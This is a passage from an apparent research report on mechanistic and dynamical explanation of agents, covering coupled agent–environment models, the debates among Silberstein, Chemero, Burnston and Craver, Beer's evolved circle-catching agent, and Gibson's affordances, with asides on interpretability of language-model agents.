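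Following a push around the loop shows why. If a researcher holds e at 1, s settles at c. If the researcher then holds s at that value and releases e, e settles at c². Each round trip multiplies a lasting push by c², which is 0.0025 at the weakest coupling in the table, 0.81 at c = 0.9 and 1.21 at c = 1.1. When this multiplier is above 1, the push grows with every trip, as sound does when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

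The slow mode and the instability are properties of the whole system, and neither the agent nor the environment is unstable alone. But both properties follow from the parts and their coupling. A researcher could measure how quickly each variable returns to equilibrium in isolation, measure the coupling by holding one variable fixed, and predict the instability before connecting the two.

The coupling can also differ between the two directions. If c₁ is the environment's effect on the agent and c₂ is the agent's effect on the environment, the rates become −1 ± √(c₁c₂). With c₁ fixed at 0.9, there is no slow mode when the agent can't affect its environment (c₂ = 0). The slow mode returns at c₂ = 0.9, and the whole system is unstable at c₂ = 1.4. At c₂ = −0.9, the environment opposes changes in the agent, and the two variables oscillate as they settle, which neither could do alone. Studying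 only the agent would reveal its own rate and c₁, but not c₂.

This supports the relational claim, since the agent alone doesn't determine the outcome. It doesn't support the non-determination claim, because the two rates and the two couplings together fully determine the outcome. Most real agents are described by nonlinear equations that no one can solve by hand, so researchers may have to simulate them, but this only makes the outcome harder to calculate.

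The modes also show that a system can be decomposed into parts that can't be localised. The combinations s + e and s − e don't affect each other, so the system divides completely into two independent processes. Neither process is located in the agent or the environment alone, since each involves both equally. Interpretability researchers often find a milder version of this, a feature spread over many neurons, but those neurons are all inside the network.

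### An argument that some biology resists decomposition

Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that mechanistic explanation has exceptions. They define mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localisation, and say that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. If they are right, philosophers must either stretch the notion of a mechanism to cover these explanations or admit that some good biological explanations aren't mechanistic.

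These explanations describe dynamics, or the overall shape of a network. In a small-world network, for example, neighbours of a node tend to be neighbours of each other, yet a short chain of links joins almost any two nodes. Epidemiologists use this structure to explain how fast a disease spreads, without referring to any particular person. But Bechtel's *Cognitive Operations in Dynamically Active Brains* argues that in the brain, dense local links allow regions to specialise, while long-range links keep them working together. A small-world brain may therefore still have parts with distinct jobs.

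Working memory is a harder case for mechanists. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* describes work by Eric Hart and Alexander Huk on macaques that had to remember something briefly before moving their eyes. During the delay, activity persisted in one area of the frontal cortex and one of the parietal cortex. The two areas were so closely linked on individual trials that Hart and Huk suggested treating them as a single functional unit. It would be wrong to say that each area holds half of the memory. The slow mode at c = 0.9 similarly keeps a trace of the push that neither variable would keep for long by itself.

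A sequel to the 2013 paper, with the same title and the suffix "2.0", recasts the argument as a dilemma for mechanists. If they insist on decomposition and localisation, their account fails for many complex biological systems. Without that requirement, it risks becoming trivial, because mechanistic explanations differed from other causal or dynamical explanations in explaining a whole by its composition.

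### The demand for real parts

Silberstein and Chemero were replying to mechanists who saw no alternative to mechanistic explanation. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to real components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations. On their view, a model that fails this requirement doesn't explain the phenomenon, even if it describes and predicts it very accurately.

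One of their examples is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people move two fingers rhythmically. People can move the fingers in mirror symmetry or in alternation, but if they start by alternating and speed up, they suddenly switch to the symmetrical pattern. In its basic form the model is one equation,

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where φ is the difference between the fingers' phases, 0 for symmetry and π for alternation. Alternation is stable as long as b is greater than a/4. The ratio of b to a falls as the movement gets faster, and at the threshold the alternating pattern gives way. The equation predicts the switch well, but φ is a relation between two moving fingers, and no component of the brain or hand corresponds to a or b. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the equation needs some account of what produces its terms before it explains anything.

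This standard is reasonable if the question is why a particular person's fingers switch, but less convincing if it is why systems with very different parts behave alike, since a detailed account of any one system would not answer that. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross 2014) argues that at least one model in neuroscience explains in a way that the mechanists' framework can't accommodate. Ross compares it to what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls a minimal model, which explains a shared pattern by showing why the differences in detail don't matter.

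The equations for s and e meet Kaplan and Craver's demand if s and e stand for real quantities and c for real influences. The slow mode is then a result of a mechanism, though not one of its parts. So a dynamical model can satisfy the mechanists while describing the kind of joint behaviour that Silberstein and Chemero emphasise.

### Parts whose jobs depend on context

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston accepts that biological systems are as complex as Silberstein and Chemero describe, but he denies that this complexity rules out decomposition. He thinks it refutes only atomism, the view that scientists can specify the parts' functions with little reference to the rest of the system and should explain the whole from these fixed functions, never the other way round.

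His alternative is contextualism, the view that a part may do different jobs in different contexts. A system is still decomposable if scientists can specify what a part does in a given context, and if the functions of different parts vary with context in different ways.

For example, neuroscientists long described the function of the brain area MT as representing motion, but later experiments showed that 94% of its cells are also selective for depth. Because the same cells respond to both, splitting MT into a motion area and a depth area wouldn't work. MT still differs from its neighbours, and scientists can say when it will represent which property. For instance, it represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so its depth function carries over from one set of contexts to another.

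Burnston's other cases concern how parts change jobs. Ryan Canolty and colleagues recorded from cells in the motor cortex of monkeys that either reached for a target or used an electrode in the brain to move a cursor. The same cells took part in both tasks, but their firing depended on a background electrical rhythm in the surrounding tissue in a way that differed between the tasks and was consistent within each. In a study of human memory, several brain areas synchronised at 1–4 Hz when people recalled where shops were, and at 7–10 Hz when they recalled the order in which they had visited them. Neuroscientists responded to these kinds of context-dependence and interaction, which supposedly defeat decomposition, by decomposing the system again for each context.

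Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, also responds to the charge of triviality. A mechanist who only relabelled every complex system as a mechanism would have no answer to this charge. Burnston instead asks mechanists to find the mechanisms by which a brain recognises its context and reorganises accordingly. This demand is substantive because researchers could look for such mechanisms and fail to find them.

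### Which argument goes through?

Burnston's reply shows that a system's complexity doesn't imply that decomposing it will fail. Scientists successfully decompose visual area MT and the motor cortex, even though both are context-sensitive. Burnston doesn't claim that every system is decomposable, so Silberstein and Chemero could still be right about particular cases.

The equations for s and e suggest what such a case would look like. Contextualism requires parts that do different things within a context, but s and e have identical equations and play identical roles in the slow mode, so there is no division of labour between them. If "mechanistic" means explaining a system by assigning different roles to different parts, the slow mode is a counterexample, and Silberstein and Chemero are right. But anyone who knows the two equations can still derive the slow mode from the parts and their coupling,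 so the counterexample doesn't show that a description of the parts and their interactions leaves anything out.

The label "mechanistic" therefore matters less than it first seems. Even contextual emergence, which Silberstein later developed with others, is much weaker than the non-determination claim. Burnston describes it as the view that context produces genuinely new forms of organisation that constrain the parts, without any new fundamental laws or break between levels of nature.

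Contextualism is a defense of circuit explanations, but it makes explanations of agents depend on facts about the environment. Burnston's contexts are often tasks, and a task involves things outside the brain, such as a target to reach for. If a component of a network does one job on a shopping site and another in a puzzle game, researchers can still describe each job correctly, but they need to describe the site and the game to do so.

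### What belongs to a mechanism?

Carl Craver's test for where a mechanism ends, mutual manipulability, requires two experiments. In one, a researcher changes a component and checks whether the behaviour of the whole changes. In the other, the researcher changes the behaviour of the whole and checks whether the component changes. Zednik explains that simple cells pass the test for edge detection because damaging them impairs an animal's ability to detect edges, and they become active when the animal detects edges.

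Things in an agent's environment can also pass the test. Editing Astra's notes about a puzzle game may change its next move, and playing the game changes the notes. A web page passes too, since altering its links changes what the agent clicks, and each click changes the page the agent sees. The wall beside the wall follower fails because moving the wall changes the follower's path, but the follower's movement doesn't change the wall.

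These results don't settle whether an agent ends at its network or includes its surroundings. The test alone is too broad, because the electricity supply also passes it. Cutting the power stops the agent, and a busy agent draws more power, but nobody would call the power station a component of a shopping agent. Craver's account also requires a component to be part of the system under study, so researchers have to choose a system before they apply the test. The web page is an input if they want to explain how a network selects a link from a given list, but it can count as a component if they want to explain how an agent finds a car, because the page is then part of the coupled system.

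Mechanists can include the environment in their explanations without giving up their method. Megan Delehanty suggested that when something outside a mechanism affects it, scientists should expand the mechanism to include that influence. Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love objected that this explains a larger mechanism instead of the original one. They also feared a regress, in which each new part depends on something earlier that scientists would also have to include.

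Burnston answers the change of subject by arguing that nobody needed to explain the original mechanism for its own sake, so scientists should look for whichever mechanism operates in the context at hand. He treats the regress as a real but empirical problem. It ends wherever a system has a natural break, which he suggests some brain rhythms may provide by resetting the system between tasks. Language-model agents often have a much clearer break, because a new session with an empty context carries nothing over from the last one unless the agent keeps notes or files. Some ecological psychologists go further and include the environment in their mechanisms from the start, an approach this report returns to when discussing affordances.

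### From located components to explanations

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) apply these ideas to artificial networks in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Much work on explainable AI produces separate tools for separate purposes. One tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which features of the input mattered most. Kästner and Crook think such tools are useful but argue that no collection of them reveals how a trained network works as a whole, which people need to know to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

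One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple with the word "phone" stuck to it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this error, and a tool that highlighted the label would have revealed that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. This is good evidence that studying a network's internals can reveal a weakness that testing misses. However, the example concerns a classifier's response to a single image, so it doesn't address what happens when the network's output changes its next input.

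To explain a system by taking it apart, researchers must find the components that matter and work out what each one does and how they work together. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate a neuron or circuit with a causal effect and treat this as an explanation. They cite a study of factual recall in a GPT model, which found that even when a fact was located in certain middle MLP layers, editing those layers was not necessarily an effective way to change it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have mistaken the layers' role because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produced its answer.

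Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood them better only after someone proposed what computations speech requires. Vilas and colleagues therefore want an explanation to state what a system does and why, give an algorithm for doing it, and show how the network carries out each step. Passing Craver's test would show that a component belongs in such an explanation, but it wouldn't supply the rest.

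Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several circuits can fit the same behaviour of a network, so even a detailed explanation may not be the only one. Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. Williams and colleagues argue that complex systems have no single true decomposition, because one mechanism can contain smaller ones and the most useful level depends on what researchers want to know. For example, an account of a reflex can treat a neuron firing as a simple event, while an account of ion channels treats it as a complicated process, and the two accounts don't conflict. Circuits at the same level that lead to different predictions are a more serious problem.

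Suppose an agent turns left whenever either of two internal detectors fires. Detector A responds to a lit passage on the left, and detector B to a wide one. In every maze used for the study, the left passage is either both lit and wide or neither, so the detectors always agree. A circuit containing only A reproduces every choice the agent makes in these mazes, and so does a circuit containing only B. Removing either detector from the network doesn't change the agent's choices, because the other still fires. A researcher could therefore publish either circuit as the explanation, but the A circuit would miss the left turn when the left passage is dark and wide, and the B circuit would miss it when the passage is lit and narrow.

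With access to the network's internals, the researcher could also expose the mistake without building a new maze, by artificially activating one detector while keeping the other silent. But the number of combinations grows quickly, to more than a million with twenty such detectors. Deciding which combinations to test requires some knowledge of the mazes the agent will meet.

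## A small evolved agent analysed from behaviour down to neurons

Researchers can follow every variable in an agent and its surroundings only when both are very small. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent small enough for this, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Its network has 14 neurons, and its world contains one object at a time. Beer compares such models to the frictionless planes of early physics. These models are too simple to predict measurements on a real animal, but they can show what an explanation of a whole agent would look like.

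He chose the task because it appears to require an internal category. In categorical perception, an animal or person sorts a continuous range of signals into distinct classes and tells signals from different classes apart better than signals within one class. The standard example is how people hear speech sounds.

### The agent and its task

The agent has a round body 30 units across and moves left or right while an object falls towards it at constant speed. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units, about 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. Seven rays fan out from the agent over 30 degrees. Each ray that meets the object sends one sensory neuron an input that grows as the object gets closer.

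The seven sensory neurons (numbered 1 to 7) connect to five interneurons (8 to 12), which connect to one another and to two motor neurons (13 and 14). Each neuron i has a state sᵢ that changes according to

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ is a bias that makes neuron j easier or harder to activate, gⱼ is a gain, and Iᵢ is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any state into an output between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. If its total input jumps to a new constant value, its state moves about 63% of the way to its new level in time τᵢ. The network's state therefore depends partly on what the rays detected a little earlier.

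The two motor neurons pull in opposite directions. If o₁₃ and o₁₄ are their outputs and x is the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, then

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

Beer fixed this layout by hand, made it mirror-symmetric, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain. The algorithm scored each candidate only on how close it ended to circles and how far from diamonds over 24 falls. Seven of 14 experiments produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent, which Beer analysed, scored 99.83% on the 24 falls after 80 generations and 97.08% on 10,000 falls from random positions. These percentages are average distance scores, not shares of correct choices.

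Some failures are unavoidable. If a diamond falls from exactly above the agent, the body, the network and the object are all symmetric, so nothing can make the agent go left rather than right, and it catches the diamond.

On a normal fall, the agent first centres the object in its view, whatever its shape, then sweeps back and forth underneath. With a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent sits directly below, while with a diamond, the agent ends with a large movement away. The two paths look alike until the agent reverses direction for the second time, when it heads back towards a circle but only pauses under a diamond before moving further off. The agent's seven rays give a very coarse image, and Beer thinks the sweeping accentuates small differences that a single glance would hardly reveal.

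### What the agent responds to

Beer made hybrid shapes on a scale from 0 (a circle) to 1 (a diamond) to find the boundary between the agent's two categories. The agent had encountered only circles and diamonds during evolution. It caught most shapes below about 0.3 and avoided most above it, and it distinguished neighbouring shapes best near that boundary. The exception was around 0.85, where the agent often caught shapes that were nearly diamonds.

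The agent told circles from diamonds mainly by their width. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the corners, three of which the agent can see. Adding either side corner to a circle made the agent avoid it, but adding the bottom corner, which points at the agent, made very little difference. With ellipses, wedges, lines and other shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at an average width of 33.1 units.

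Beer then tested when the agent decides. He replaced a circle with a diamond, or a diamond with a circle, at different moments of the fall and recorded whether the agent still responded to the original shape. If it did, it was already committed to that response. The agent's commitment came and went during the fall. When the original shape was a circle, the agent was uncommitted while centring the object, largely committed during the first sweep, and uncommitted again during later sweeps except at each reversal. Its commitment became stable only when the movement was nearly over.

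He also held objects still at various heights, so that the agent could move but the object could not fall:

| Height of object | Circle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 175 to 200 | centred | centred |
| 100 to 150 | scanned | scanned at a higher frequency |
| 75 | centred | avoided |
| 50 | avoided | centred |

The response in the last row is the opposite of the correct one. The agent would not normally face this situation, because by the time an object is that low, the agent has already centred a circle or moved away from a diamond.

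### From the coupled system to the neurons

Beer analysed the agent at three levels, starting with the agent and its environment as a single system. The states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent describe this system completely, giving 16 variables. Because a path through 16 dimensions is impossible to visualise, he looked for a few variables that would show the structure, and chose the two position variables and the output of interneuron 9.

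Plotted this way, the 24 falls form two bundles of paths, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right. The bundles cross as the agent sweeps. For a circle, they cross three times and then merge at the midline instead of crossing a fourth time, so the agent catches the circle. For wider objects, the crossings come earlier in the fall, so the bundles spread apart rather than merge at that point. At about 0.8 on the shape scale, they start to merge at the third crossing, which causes the mistaken catches of near-diamonds.

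Beer predicted from the shape of the paths, without using the network's wiring, that still wider objects would produce two more sets of mistakes, one at the second crossing and one at the first. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both, one between about 47.7 and 54.5 units and the other from about 59 units upwards. The agent had not encountered such wide objects during its evolution.

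The bundles are mostly a description, and Beer wanted to know what produces them. To find out, he analysed the agent separately from its environment. He fixed an object at each position in the agent's view and calculated where the network would eventually settle and how fast the agent would then be moving. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops. The borders lie where the object just touches a ray, so the top of the central region rises in proportion to the object's width.

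During a real fall, the object moves across this map. The network keeps moving toward the value for the object's current position but lags behind because its neurons respond slowly. This lag, which Beer calls neuronal inertia, carries the agent past the midline until the centring regions turn it back, producing a sweep. When Beer reduced the inertia by shortening the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart. With a circle, the agent eventually runs out of inertia in the central region and stays there. With a diamond, the avoidance regions are larger and reach higher, and they push the agent aside before it can settle. Beer also used the map to predict fairly accurately the widths at which the extra mistakes would begin.

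The map alone can't explain every outcome. Beer followed two circles and two diamonds through the central region, where the settled velocity is zero for all four. The agent stopped under one circle and one diamond and moved away from the other two. The outcome depended on the network's state when the object entered the region and on how the object's position changed while inside it.

At the third level, Beer traced the map and the lag to particular neurons. Interneuron 10 has a small role, as removing it lowered the score from 99.38% to 99.18% for diamonds and from 95.08% to 88.77% for circles. The other four interneurons form mirror-image pairs. In all four, inhibition outweighs excitation when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven, and this creates the central region.

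Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps in one direction. In earlier sweeps, it stays active until the object reaches the rays on the far side, which inhibit it. On the final sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active early, inhibits interneuron 9 and pushes the motors the opposite way. If this stops the agent, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object enters the central region should make it overshoot. When Beer did this, the agent ran past the circle and then avoided it, much as it would a diamond.

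This is strong evidence for a circuit explanation, of the same kind as the evidence for the agreement circuit in pythia-1b. Beer identified an internal connection and correctly predicted what would happen without it. But he chose when to cut the connection based on the object's position, which he could not have learned by inspecting the network.

### What Beer concluded

Beer found no detector for circles or corners, no combination of interneurons that represents an object's width, and no straightforward neural counterpart of the decision. The same interneurons are active several times in every fall, whatever the object's shape. He concludes that the behaviour is a property only of the coupled system of brain, body and environment, and that the network does not really "know" the difference between circles and diamonds. The experiment with stationary objects supports this conclusion. The network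 responds correctly when an object is held still at a height of 75, but its response is reversed at 50. The agent's movements add up to the right choice only with the timing of a normal fall.

Beer also insists that to explain how the behaviour arises, researchers must decompose the coupled system into its components and study their interaction, not just describe the whole. Separating agent from environment is exact only when the agent settles much faster than its input changes, a condition close to Simon's near-decomposability. Beer's agent doesn't meet this condition, so he had to add the lag to his map. He warns against expecting too much of explanations by components, since in a loop each effect soon becomes a cause. But he denies that this makes the agent's own contribution impossible to understand.

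Beer's study therefore supports the relational claim but counts against the stronger view that an agent's contribution can't be studied separately. It doesn't support the non-determination claim, because sixteen equations and a starting state determine everything the agent does, including its mistakes.

### A different agent for the same task

Beer had evolved agents for this task some years before he published the analysis, and had asked whether they contained circle or diamond detectors. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for a course at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick studied this question with an agent he had evolved using the same network layout.

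His agent also relied on width. It treated a circle 42.4 units across as a diamond, and a diamond shrunk to a width of 30 as a circle. To find out which of the seven sensors mattered, Fitzpatrick gave one sensor the signal for the opposite shape while the other six received the true one, which would be impossible with a real animal. Only two sensors made much difference. As the agent passes under a diamond, the periods when these two sensors are active overlap, while under a circle there is a gap between them. Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's behaviour all the way from attraction to avoidance by artificially changing the length of the gap.

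The neurons were harder to interpret. Every interneuron's activation correlated with the object's width, which is unsurprising because every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. Fitzpatrick then briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times. Perturbing three of the five had little effect at any time. Perturbing the other two reversed the agent's response, but only between roughly steps 50 and 100 of a run of about 300. A probe might therefore have recovered the width from any of the five, including the three that hardly affected the response.

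Fitzpatrick declined to call the state of those two neurons a representation because it lasts only briefly, occurs at different times depending on the distance to the object, and involves the mirror-image pair of neurons when the object is on the other side. He preferred to speak of a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends the system down one of two paths. This objection to circuit explanations is weaker than it may seem, because the agreement circuit is also tied to particular positions in the sentence. Circuit researchers could describe Fitzpatrick's two neurons in the same way if they stated when and on which side the description applies.

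The agents also differed. Beer's became committed and uncommitted several times, whereas Fitzpatrick's stopped responding to a change of shape after a certain point. In another agent that Fitzpatrick evolved, one neuron was highly active for diamonds and much less so for circles. Fitzpatrick denied that this showed the neuron was a representation, because a representation has to represent something to a user, and he couldn't identify a convincing user inside the agent. One could reply that the motor neurons count as users if they respond to the signal. The absence of a detector is a finding about the particular agent that Beer analysed, since an agent evolved for almost the same problem can have a neuron that looks much like a detector.

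### Judging and acting

The philosopher Andy Clark praises Beer's analysis in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* but doubts that it would extend to agents that do know the difference between circles and diamonds. He imagines a child playing the task as a video game. She may make a wrong move, know at once that it is wrong, and be unable to correct it. He also gives an everyday example, in which a person reads and understands a "Do Not Flush" sign on a faulty toilet and then flushes it.

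In such cases, the person's actions don't match their judgment. Beer's method describes neural, bodily and environmental variables in one mathematical language and treats them all alike. Clark worries that this hides a difference between things that affect action directly and things that affect it by changing what someone thinks or remembers. He accepts that things other than neurons can play the second role, since people can also keep track of a number with their fingers or with pen and paper. But he suspects that researchers would find inner states that code for the shapes in an agent that really knows the difference between them.

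Clark also questions the experiment on decisions. Beer counts a decision as made only once the agent is committed to it, but people often make a firm decision and later change it. An agent that reverses course when a circle turns into a diamond may be responding correctly to new evidence. Clark's objection is right about the meaning of "decision", but Beer's agent responds to a swap made at one moment, ignores one made slightly later, and responds again to one made later still. Changing its mind in response to new evidence would not by itself produce that pattern, whereas the changing relation between the network's state and the object's position does.

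Beer's agent can't provide evidence about Clark's main concern, because its movements are the only sign of what it judges. Beer concedes that some people may think the task is too simple to count as interesting cognition, partly because the object never leaves the agent's view. Language-model agents are closer to Clark's case because they can write that a link is probably wrong and then click on it. Researchers can therefore look separately for what produced the written judgement and what produced the click.

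### Memory in the position of the body

An agent's body can carry information about the past without the network storing it. In the falling-object task, the agent's horizontal distance from the object is its starting distance plus the sum of its earlier movements, and this distance determines which rays the object will meet next. If a researcher reset all 14 neurons halfway through a fall but left the body in place, the distance would still depend on the earlier sweeps.

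Memory matters more when the agent has to compare two objects. *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* describes Beer's work with Paul Williams on a task in which two objects of different sizes fall one after the other. The agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so information about the first object's size must last until the second arrives. Evolution produced both largely disembodied solutions and strongly embodied ones.

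An agent could use its body's position to remember an object's size. Suppose it comes to rest 2 units from the centre after a small object and 10 units away after a large one. If the second object always falls in the same place, it will meet different rays in the two cases, so the agent can respond correctly without any neuron storing the first object's size. Someone who searched the network between the two falls would find no memory there. Moving the body from 2 to 10 units would change the later choice, but the same move might not affect the choice of an agent that stores the size in its neurons. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing puzzle games also stored information outside its network, though in a form that people can read.

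Beer analyses such agents with both dynamical systems theory and information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one variable from another. He regards them as two ways of looking at the same system rather than as rival accounts of cognition. The choice between them matters less here than which parts of the system the researcher analyses, because neither would find a memory held in the body if applied to the neurons alone.

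### A live loop and a recording

If a network's behaviour depends on being in a loop with its surroundings, one way to test this is to break the loop and play the network a recording of the same input. Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, did this with a simulated robot that has two wheels and climbs towards the source of a stimulus such as light. The robot's "brain" is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation, which earlier described two moving fingers, with a sensor input added:

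dφ/dt = 1 + I − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between two oscillating parts of the brain, and it sets the speed of each wheel. The input I is the rate at which the stimulus changes as the robot moves, multiplied by the sensor's sensitivity s.

The robot's behaviour depends on s. Below about 2.4 it moves in repeated corkscrew turns, at 2.5 it takes a fairly direct route, and at higher values it spirals in slowly. The three equations that describe the robot and its environment together show an abrupt change at 2.4, which explains why the corkscrew movement stops. The brain equation without input shows no such change. For every value of s, it has one stable state and returns to it at the same rate, 8.87. This is expected, because s only multiplies an input that the isolated brain doesn't receive. Aguilera and colleagues call the two systems somewhat incommensurable.

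The recording is a fairer comparison. A second copy of the brain, φ*, received exactly the input that the moving robot generated, but its own output moved nothing. Near the stable state, the difference between the copy and the original shrinks as

φ*(t) − φ(t) = [φ*(0) − φ(0)] e^(−8.87t)

After one unit of time, about 0.014% of the initial difference is left, so a copy that starts in a different state from the original will soon closely match it. A copy that starts in the same state will do exactly what the original does.

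Aguilera and colleagues found lasting differences between the two brains only when something kept disturbing them. With separate random noise in each, the gap between them varied about six times as much as the difference in noise that caused it. They also plotted how φ changes at each value of φ over a long run, and the plots for the live brain and the copy looked very different. They conclude that the live loop is needed to produce the live pattern. However, to sample many situations, they reset the live system to random values every 20 milliseconds. At the rate given above, a difference shrinks by only about 16% in that time, so the copy had little time to converge with the live brain between resets. Much of the difference between the plots may come from these resets.

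So the result gives no reason to think that being in a loop adds anything to the network's response to a given input. But a recording does not react to the network. In the two-variable system of the previous section, a push to the agent lasted under strong coupling because the environment kept returning part of it. If the environment's values came from a recording, the push would fade as fast as if the two were not coupled. A researcher who worked only with the recording would conclude that the push hardly mattered.

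The same reasoning applies to Beer's agent. Its equations contain no randomness, so if someone restarted its network from its original state and fed it the sensor readings from a successful catch, the motor neurons would repeat their original outputs. In this limited sense, the network alone responds differently to circles and diamonds. But those readings depended on how the network had moved the agent's body beneath the falling object.

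Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, evolved an agent that uses a single distance sensor to tell wide shapes from narrow ones. They started with the environment rather than the network, working out how the sensor reading would change with any possible movement. This relationship depends on the body and the surroundings, not on the network controlling the agent. They correctly predicted from its symmetry that reversing the motor signal would make the agent scan the opposite side of the shape. But they could not tell from the relationship alone how the agent distinguishes the shapes, because that also depends on which movements the network produces. An account of the surroundings alone is therefore incomplete, as is an account of the network alone, because the behaviour depends on both.

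### From 14 neurons to large networks

Beer is cautious about extending his results. When he wrote, he had not yet compared his agent with others evolved for the same task, as he and his colleagues had done with a large set of evolved circuits for walking. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, defend his models as real explanations. They also argue that such models can correct mistaken ideas about which behaviours require internal representations. Beer's agent does this for sorting, because it sorts objects reliably although he found no part that detects either class. Larger networks could also work this way, so an agent's ability to sort objects doesn't prove that it contains a detector for them.

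Unlike this agent, some large networks do contain detectors, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the plural-noun neurons in pythia-1b. Training may partly explain the difference. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded five interneurons for bringing one body to the right place, while a language model has to predict text about many subjects, so a feature that is useful in one sentence is likely to be useful in many others.

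Neuronal inertia has no direct counterpart in a transformer. Beer's neurons carry their state from one moment to the next, whereas a transformer's activations at each step depend only on its weights and the text in its context. Researchers can therefore save the full context of a language-model agent's run and reproduce its activations later, apart from small rounding differences. This is enough for observing the network, but if they change an activation partway through the run and the agent picks a different link, the recording doesn't show which page would have come next. They then need the live environment or a good simulation of it.

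Beer's map of the agent's responses is much harder to reproduce on a larger scale. He could calculate it because the object's position in the agent's view has only two coordinates, but even then he couldn't visualise the full dynamics of his 16 variables. So he concentrated on the small part of the possible states that the agent visits in normal behaviour. People who study large networks can do the same if they know which websites or games the agent will use.

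## Affordances and the claim that lower-level facts do not fix behaviour

Beer's sixteen equations determine everything his simulated agent does. Nobody can write such equations for a person, so psychologists who study people in their surroundings need another way to describe the relationship. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American psychologist James Gibson developed ecological psychology, which describes an environment by what it allows an animal to do. This approach is one of the main sources of the relational claim, and some of its language also suggests the non-determination claim, that lower-level facts do not fix the relations on which behaviour depends.

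### What an environment offers

Gibson called opportunities for action "affordances". A mug affords grasping to an animal with a large enough hand, and a street affords crossing to someone who can walk fast enough. In *Affordance switching in self-organizing brain-body-environment systems*, Raja and de Wit (2024) point out that crossing a street also depends on social norms, so an affordance can involve much more than the shapes of things.

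Gibson thought that the light reaching a moving animal already has enough structure to specify what the animal can do, whereas most theories of perception hold that the brain has to build a model of the world from incomplete sensory signals. For example, everything in view streams outwards from the point you are heading for when you walk forwards, and inwards when you walk backwards. This pattern does not depend on the colours and shapes of the objects, so it reliably indicates how you are moving. Ecological psychologists call such patterns ecological information, and they hold that animals perceive affordances directly by detecting it.

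Researchers disagree about what an affordance is. Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, traces the dispute to Gibson, who first described affordances as something the environment offers and two pages later as "neither an objective property nor a subjective property". Michael Turvey developed the first idea, treating affordances as dispositions of the environment, like the solubility of sugar, which sugar has even when it is dry. Anthony Chemero and Thomas Stoffregen developed the second, treating them as relations between an animal and its environment. Golonka and Wilson (2019), in *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, side with Turvey because they find dispositions more useful in research. Raja and de Wit think their own argument works on either view.

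### The highest step a person can climb

In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), William Warren used stairs to show how to measure an affordance. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes how he divided adult men into a short group and a tall group, showed them steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. He took the critical height to be the one that participants judged climbable half the time.

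The tall men accepted higher steps, but when Warren divided each group's critical height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared. Both groups accepted steps up to about 0.88 of their leg length, which he measured as standing height minus sitting height. So someone with 75 cm legs would accept steps up to 66 cm, and someone with 90 cm legs would accept steps up to 79 cm. A 70 cm step is therefore climbable only for the person with longer legs.

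Warren also had a biomechanical model that predicts the limit:

critical height = leg + upper leg − lower leg

When a person stands on one straight leg and folds the other up as far as it will go, the hip is one leg length above the floor, the raised knee is an upper-leg length above the hip, and the foot hangs a lower-leg length below the knee. If the upper leg makes up 44% of the leg and the lower leg 56%, the highest step the foot can reach is 1 + 0.44 − 0.56 = 0.88 of leg length. In another part of the study, Warren measured how much energy people used when climbing, and the step height they preferred by eye matched the one he predicted from those measurements.

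This is good evidence that people see steps in relation to their own bodies. The exact figure needs more care, because it comes from the judgements of adult men, and later researchers have defined the critical point differently, some as the highest step a person can actually manage.

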